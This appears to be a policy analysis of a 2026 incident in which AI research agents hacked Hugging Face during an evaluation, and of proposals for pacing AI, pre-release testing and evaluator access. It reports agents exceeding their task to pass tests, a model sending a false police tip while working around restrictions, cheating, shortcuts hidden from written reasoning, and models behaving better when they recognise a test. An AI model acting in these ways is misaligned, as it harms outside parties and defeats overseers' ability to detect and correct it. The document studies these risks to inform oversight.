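The break-in is enough to establish the first premise, because it affected a real company and no human attacker planned it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also mentions similar escapes at Anthropic and dozens of other incidents that METR had documented at the major AI companies. The other known cases were less severe, but they make it reasonable for the signatories to write of "systems" in the plural.

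One case is weak evidence of how often such things happen, and this one arose in unusual conditions. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The agents also had far more computing time than customers get, and many of them had a task with no honest solution. A hospital that uses a released model for its paperwork can therefore learn very little from the incident. It is more informative about how a leading company handled its strongest unreleased system. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it.

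METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The three of them also had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The main counts are still fairly reliable, since they are based on the message records and OpenAI had no interest in making them larger.

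How much the incident should worry governments depends on its cause. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, offers two explanations. The first is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If that was the only cause, better isolation and monitoring would largely solve the problem, and OpenAI says it has introduced both. The second, more serious explanation is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. In that case, better isolation might work only until agents understand it well enough to plan around it.

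METR's findings fit both explanations. A company that misses an attack from its own computers has an ordinary security problem. Hundreds of agents knowingly exceeding their task is a different kind of problem, and a firewall wouldn't change their inclination to do it. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which should reassure anyone who feared they were after power, but even that narrow aim was enough to lead to a crime.

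### From the employees' letter to the UN panel

OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signers by the next day. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation arrives before people can understand the last.

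The signers wanted the world to be able to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, so Digi.no's later description of this as an appeal to slow development was too strong. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi quotes a similar statement from OpenAI, which expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

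By September the risks seemed closer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting a system's goals to match what its developers intend. A few days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10 percent risk of extinction the same week. In the post that Digi.no quotes, he wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone, but gave the figure as his personal view.

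The warning that reached the most people was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thought that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

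Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want to halt training. He proposed first placing evaluators inside every frontier company, which Anthropic would do even if its rivals didn't. The next step would be common limits among companies in democracies, and the last would be an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised outside evaluators access too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, also names Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, as a supporter.

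Amodei also gives a reason for acting now rather than earlier, which the call does not. People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but he thinks it would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The scientific panel's warning came out on 21 September, the same day as the call. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 independent experts. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that loss of control requires three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026)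 dates the Hugging Face hack to "between May and July". The attack took only a few days in July, but OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty about whether one will happen as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

These people disagree about how serious the risks are. The employees thought a slowdown might become necessary, Amodei wanted one immediately, and Hubinger talked about extinction. The signatories wrote only that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", a claim that all of these people could accept. Showing that Hubinger's figure is far too high would therefore not refute the second premise.

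### Self-interest and alarmism

Many of these warnings come from people who sell AI. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The essay gives some support for this reading, since it says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then called for a national testing law and a block on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. The block would also hold back foreign competitors. Musk's support is less independent than it looks, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

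Amodei writes that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which is when an industry shapes the rules to its own benefit. But self-interest doesn't explain all of the warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and the experts on the UN panel don't speak for a company with a model to sell. A motive also doesn't make a warning false, and the attack took place whether or not Anthropic gains from talking about it.

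Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to the industry policing itself and to Amodei deciding the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is awkward for Amodei but helps the call, because it supplies the step missing from the signatories' argument. If competition pushes every company to hurry, someone outside the race has to set the limits. The experts Nolan consulted similarly say that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals.

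Companies do sometimes slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and in August the company said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. But in both cases OpenAI decided when to slow down and could decide when to speed up again.

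Donald Trump objects that the warnings are alarmist, and in September he blamed "very negative forces" for them, according to The Times of Israel. His objection is strongest against Hubinger's estimate, which is a personal figure posted on social media without a calculation that others could check. Amodei's forecast can be tested, but not before March 2027, the earliest date in it. The objection has little force against the call, which contains no forecast, or against the first premise, which is about something that has already happened.

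Trump's own government also behaved as if some of the concerns were justified. Nolan describes two months in which it restricted frontier models and released them selectively. After the June decision against Anthropic's models, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found that it had similar capabilities. A president can reject predictions of doom and still restrict a hacking tool without contradicting himself, but the restrictions make it hard to argue that there was nothing to manage.

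### How fast the danger is coming

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raised a more careful objection in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital or a ministry takes years to rearrange its work around a new tool, however good the tool is. If they are right, society has more time than test scores alone would suggest.

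This holds better for jobs and public services than for accidents inside AI companies. The agents in July could act before any institution adopted them, since OpenAI was running them on its own computers with a great deal of computing time. Slow adoption therefore didn't protect Hugging Face, though it does protect the public from a system that few people use yet. The three researchers call for institutional reform and for a society better able to withstand AI's harms, so they object more to the urgency of the warnings than to what the signatories want done.

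Evidence from Google DeepMind is relevant to Amodei's claim about speed. In October, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In a later interview, which The News International covered on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

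Both statements may be true. Further gains may be getting harder to find, and AI's help could be keeping the rate steady. A measured index is better evidence than an executive's remark, but the remark is more recent. DeepMind's figures are evidence against a dramatic acceleration across the whole industry by October, but they don't show what was happening at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The second premise doesn't depend on AI development accelerating. Development can get ahead of risk management even at a constant speed if institutions move more slowly. The Dutch government, for example, had spent months considering whether to have a safety institute. Acceleration would leave governments less time, which matters for how firm the demands should be, but they would be short of time even without it.

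### What the signatories mean by "control"

The leaders' demand for "human direction, oversight and control" conflates at least three things. The first is people directing a system so that it does what they want and stays within the limits they set. The second is people being able to stop it, whatever it is doing. The third is states governing the companies that build it, by making them test, delay or withdraw a model.

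The UN panel defines loss of control more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or stop it. This definition does not cover the power of states over companies. Støre's remark about arms makers shows how easily people discussing AI can move from one meaning of control to the other, by treating companies' loss of control over their products as a reason for the state to take control of the companies.

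In July OpenAI failed to direct its agents. It had given them a narrow task, and hundreds of them did something else. OpenAI kept the power to stop them, at least formally, since it later deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it. But for about a week nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

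By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and a large share of the agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. Being able to stop a system is therefore much less useful without being able to notice what it is doing. The word "oversight" in the leaders' phrase would cover this, though they don't explain it.

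The Dutch loss of access in June, which Aerdts confirmed to parliament, is the opposite case. A state controlled a company, and the company could stop its product at once. Customers lost access to the models even though they had been directing them without trouble. Only the US government had this control, so a demand that "states" should govern AI companies doesn't specify which states.

Both kinds of control were at issue with the GPT-5.6 models that summer. American officials had enough power over OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test. A government can control what a company sells while knowing very little about what the company runs on its own computers.

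A person can also have full control of a model while the law fails to control how they use it, as when a criminal uses an obedient model to break into a bank. Amodei lists such misuse beside loss of control among AI's main risks, and the two call for partly different remedies. Better alignment makes a system follow its user's wishes more faithfully, which doesn't prevent the break-in unless the developer has also trained the system to refuse such requests.

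Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a reaction to the UN week, claims that AI companies "have already lost control of their products". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI. The claim is fair for the agents in July if control means directing what a model does, but it goes too far if control means being able to stop one, because OpenAI shut down the research model once it understood what had happened. Aguirre wants licences, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous developments. These would be ways for states to govern companies, and the case for them doesn't depend on whether anyone has lost the ability to switch a model off. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, connects the meanings of control better when he writes that loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or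 required)" to hold a model back.

The signatories mostly cite failures to direct AI systems as their reasons, but most of their demands are about governing companies. Testing and independent evaluation could show whether a model follows its instructions, and common standards could make companies act on the result. None of the demands is about stopping a system that is already running. The signatories don't ask companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, and they don't propose who could order a shutdown, which Nicolaï asked the Dutch government four days after the release.

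## Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation

Testing is the area where companies already do the most of what the signatories ask. According to the UK government, leading companies and governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, on a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment, with governments playing a role in the testing. Nearly three years later, the signatories went further by calling for "mandatory" testing.

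The call does not say who would make testing mandatory or what should happen when a model fails, and its wording allows at least three arrangements. A company can adopt its own rule against releasing untested models, which it can later change or waive. A legislature can make testing a legal duty but let the company decide what to do about a bad result. Or the legislature can require a licence, so that a model can't be released until somebody outside the company has accepted the test result, as most countries do with medicines.

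If testers find a week before launch that a model can help a beginner attack a hospital's network, what happens next depends on which rule applies. A company bound only by its own rule does whatever it promised to do. A company with a duty to test records the finding but may still launch. A company that needs a licence can't launch.

Read strictly, the call is only for a rule that a company sets for itself, but Stanciuc writes that the statement "asks for mandatory pre-release testing of AI models", which sounds more like a law. A government that signed could defend either reading, and the difference matters a great deal to a company planning a release.

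### How a company tests a model

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains some of the most detailed public instructions for testing. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that follows the code first decides what to test for. It must always cover four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its staff write scenarios of how the model could cause each kind of harm and normally define levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

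Testers then check the model for dangerous abilities. To find out the most it can do, they give it tools, computing time and carefully written instructions. They often use a version with few safeguards, because refusals reveal little about the model's abilities. The code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out those abilities as the people likely to misuse the model.

The simplest tests of a model's abilities are sets of exam questions. Others give the model a whole task, such as finding a flaw in a program inside a closed environment. The most direct tests measure how much the model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good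 evidence about those models, but it came out in February 2026, long after companies had released the mid-2025 models. A company is unlikely to wait for such a study before each launch.

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. Testers might give it a task that is much easier to finish by breaking a rule, then count how often it breaks the rule. Across 25 scenarios in the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

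Specialists known as red teams then test the safeguards by trying to get forbidden help from the version that customers will use and checking whether its filters and monitoring work. A model can do alarmingly well on the ability tests and still be fit for release if these protections work, so a company that relies on them has to test them thoroughly.

Finally, under the code, the company compares the results with its own criteria, adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Before the model goes on the market, the company has to write a report for the European AI Office explaining why it is going ahead, when its reasons would no longer hold, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

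### How much access is sufficient

Evaluator access is what an outside evaluator may see and use. How much access is "sufficient", the word used in the call, depends on the claim the evaluator has to check.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, like a customer's | Whether the product gives harmful help, including under attack | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
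| A version without safeguards | How good the model is at dangerous tasks | How it would behave with nobody prompting it to do harm |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it mentions a test, a broken rule or an intention to mislead | Whether the text reflects what drives its behaviour |
| The model's internals | Whether it shows internal signs of recognising a test, and what it does when researchers alter them | How the company uses the model |
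| Company records and staff | Whether the company ran the tests it describes, and what happened during internal use | Anything that nobody recorded |

The internals include the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations, which are the values the model computes as it runs.

An evaluator who can only send a model ordinary queries can easily judge it safer than it is. When the model refuses a request, a safeguard has worked once, but the model may still be able to do what was asked. That matters if a criminal steals the model or the company publishes the weights, because people can then remove many of the safeguards.

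A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive, as it did when METR investigated the July attack, but training can make that reasoning less reliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An evaluator who saw only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Evaluators therefore also need records of how the company trained the model to judge how far to trust its reasoning.

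Under the code, a company gives outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internals where appropriate. It also gives them information about the training data, a computing budget and enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train the next version to answer them well.

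The Commission has stronger powers when it evaluates a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track its evaluators.

Companies reasonably object to this much access because each additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by working on the company's premises or hardware, but they then depend on the company for the machines.

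The evaluators' independence is also hard to guarantee. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models probably learned by working for developers as employees or contractors. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. That is sensible as long as evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the Commission to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

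### The rules in force in late 2026

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find weaknesses and document the results. The article sets no deadline for the tests, but *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, calls for testing a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". It allows the testing to be internal or external.

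Independent evaluation is therefore not a strict legal duty in the EU. A company that follows the code commits to it, but a company can also use other means to show the Commission that it complies. Even the code lets a company skip independent evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than an earlier model that has already been through the process. The second is when the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, in which case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception doesn't conflict with the aims of the call, because a model that extends the frontier shouldn't qualify. The second could matter a lot if there are too few evaluators.

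Companies don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. But the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets it evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The July regulation added the power to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. That regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

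This amounts to a veto rather than a licence, because a model can be released unless the authority acts. A veto is only useful if the authority notices the problem in time, and the EU has few evaluators. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, whereas the experts who led the work on the code had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. The AI Office began with written questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions under Article 55 for developers of the most capable models.

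Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the law is less clear. Article 92 covers general-purpose models, and the act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A finished model awaiting launch is arguably past that stage. The emergency power to keep a model off the market also suggests that the Commission expects to examine some models before release. A company could still contest this, and the dispute might not be settled before the launch.

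The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties to do so. Developers write their own frameworks, but the state can penalise them for not complying. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. The law apparently does not require them to involve outside evaluators at all.

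An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to assess their models' risks before release, subject to outside audits, and would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, although he agreed, according to another Assembly analysis, that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

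New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 originally prohibited deployments that pose risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Legislators then replaced its text with the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is organised around transparency, reporting and disclosure. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the new version as closer to the Californian law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Separately, a state research centre will test models so that New York doesn't have to rely on companies' own safety claims, according to Shanklin's November report, *New York will independently test AI models* (2026). Such testing comes closer than a duty to publish to the independent evaluation that the call demands.

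*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the laws in California, New York and Illinois by AEI, a conservative American think tank, argues for starting with disclosure because technology changes faster than detailed rules. It adds that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This is true, but a company with weak commitments can comply just as easily as one with strong ones.

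The British and American governments also test models, through institutes that depend on the companies' cooperation. The drafters of the European code praised the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting experts from leading companies, and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation was also built on voluntary agreements with developers. The US government stopped two Anthropic models in June, but it used export controls rather than a law on testing.

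Seven weeks after the call, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Declaration, as did the Netherlands. The declaration, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The Next Web reported that the promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate". Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

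### Proposals for a licence or a veto in the United States

In July, two months before the call, the heads of three leading companies, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They also wanted a single body that could restrict access to the most dangerous models, but they disagreed on how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the American aviation authority, that could block a release.

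Amodei's plan of November 2026 would apply earlier in development. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress earlier that autumn was less demanding. According to The Next Web, it would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

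Members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills by 4 December, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one that would create a full licence, requiring approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies.

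| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Requirement | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | A duty to test, plus outside evaluation for companies that follow the code | The company, unless the Commission intervenes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework that binds the company | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Transparency and reporting, close to California's law | The company |
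| British and American institutes | Operating | Tests by agreement with companies | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | The company, unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | The government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The company, unless the government blocks it |
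| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | The company, though the government could block risky training |

A licence requirement prevents a company in a hurry from overruling a bad test result. But officials must then use the results to decide yes or no, and they can't decide well if the tests are poor.

### What a clean test can prove

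Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs on average, and that testers run it 1,000 times. The chance that any one run goes well is 0.9999. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them go well is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905

so the testers miss the behaviour about 90 percent of the time. After release, a popular model can easily reach a million uses, and at the same rate those would produce about 100 cases.

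The calculation also works in reverse. Let p be the unknown rate of the behaviour and n the number of runs, all of them clean. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, they would get a clean series less than 5 percent of the time.

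After a thousand clean runs, the behaviour could still occur at a rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 times in a million uses. To show that it happens no more than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 clean runs, and a limit of once in a million requires about 3 million. Running that many tests is feasible for short questions that a computer can grade, but much less so for tasks that take an agent a day and produce records that someone has to read.

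Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that testers recognise every case. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July influenced each other, so they amounted to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials. The test also has to resemble real use, including languages, tools and requests that nobody at the company thought of.

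A good red team looks for the situations in which a model is most likely to fail, rather than choosing cases at random. It may find in an afternoon a failure that would take 100,000 ordinary runs to appear. This is the best answer to the objection that rare failures take too many runs to find, and it is a good reason to test before release. But a targeted search doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. If the red team finds nothing, officials know that capable people looked and found no failures, but they can't use that to estimate how many accidents to expect.

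Testing is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A duty to test, combined with a power to stop models that fail, makes good use of evidence of danger. A licence also requires evidence of safety, so officials would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and a company could present their approval as proof that its model is safe.

### Harm during the test

The July attack came from inside an evaluation, so a duty to test before release could not have prevented it by itself. More testing might lead to more such accidents, especially if less experienced organisations run the tests.

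Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, according to Fortune, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

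Withholding internet access was a sensible precaution because it limits the harm a model can do, but testers then learn less about how the model behaves with the internet, which many customers will give it. Tests of dangerous abilities present the same difficulty, because the strong tools and weak safeguards that make them most informative also let the model do more harm.

Companies can reduce the risk by testing in stages, starting with weak tools and monitoring constantly. Companies that follow the European code do something similar, running lighter tests at set points during development before the full assessment. The code also includes security measures for when evaluators get deeper access. The call could have added that companies must contain and monitor the tests. Skipping the tests would be worse, because customers would be the first to discover what the model can do.

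### Models that never reach a release

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it has not released to the public. The July attack came mainly from such a model, and these models may become more common. In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many of them no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely.

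A rule that applies only at release gives companies a reason to keep a dangerous model in-house, where it can write code, run experiments and help train its successor. In California, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company can use one internally without publishing the report that a release requires. But large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. That is a slow defence against the danger that the lead sponsors of the three state laws described on 3 September. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they warned that essential systems are at risk if researchers can't reliably stop models from "going rogue".

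In the EU, it is doubtful whether the act covers a model that never goes on the market, because its definition excludes models in research and development. The code covers slightly more, since companies that follow it promise to proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only if they find the risks acceptable. However, the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market.

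Companies can object that they produce many versions of a model and that a month of outside testing for each would halt research. This is a good argument against testing every version, but it doesn't apply to the few that a company uses on a large scale. A rule could take effect when a model gets broad access to the company's systems or starts doing a substantial share of its research. Amodei's waiting period and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act both target this stage. The MONITOR Act's approval, as Transformer describes it, comes only before release.

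The call's phrase "pre-deployment testing" can cover such internal use, unlike Stanciuc's "pre-release testing" or California's definition of "deploy".

### Models that recognise a test

A test also loses value if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. The models in this study are now old, and later ones are probably better at this.

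Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding from its user that it had broken a rule. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the evaluations can't measure how much.

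The rule of three shows how much this could weaken the evidence from testing. If a model recognises 80 percent of its tests and always behaves well in them, only 200 of 1,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour then rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. In practice, testers don't know which 200 runs these are.

Under the European code, companies must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, including by deliberately performing badly. Testers can build tests from records of real use, so that they look less artificial, or examine the model's internals. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved somewhat worse. An evaluator who can only send queries can't repeat that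 experiment, which is a strong argument for including internals in "sufficient access".

Companies can also monitor a model after release, when it is in real use. The code requires this, along with free access for an adequate number of outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one. A company that finds a problem can restrict or withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own computers. If the company has published the weights, other people keep their copies, so any serious fault has to be found before release.

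## Common standards, shared incident reports and access for all regions

The second demand, addressed to governments and regional organisations, has three parts that depend on each other. If California and the European Union count different events as incidents, nobody can add up their reports. Even if the definitions match, a country without specialists can't do much with the reports.

### What a common standard would fix

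Suppose two institutes give the same model a set of hacking tasks, and it solves each task in 10 percent of attempts. One institute allows a single attempt per task. The other allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

so one institute reports a score of about 10 percent and the other about 65 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but a minister who saw both scores would think they belonged to different models. A standard for test methods would fix the number of attempts, the tools and computing time, whether the safeguards are on, and how testers grade an answer. It should leave the questions open, so that companies can't train for them.

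A standard would also settle which risks everyone tests for. A company may have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation under the European code but not under California's law. The code's compulsory list includes manipulation, while California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

Incident reports need a common form too. A useful report gives the model version, the instructions, the safeguards that were active, and the dates of both the event and its discovery. Without the date of discovery, nobody can tell whether a company reported late.

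### Who writes the standards now

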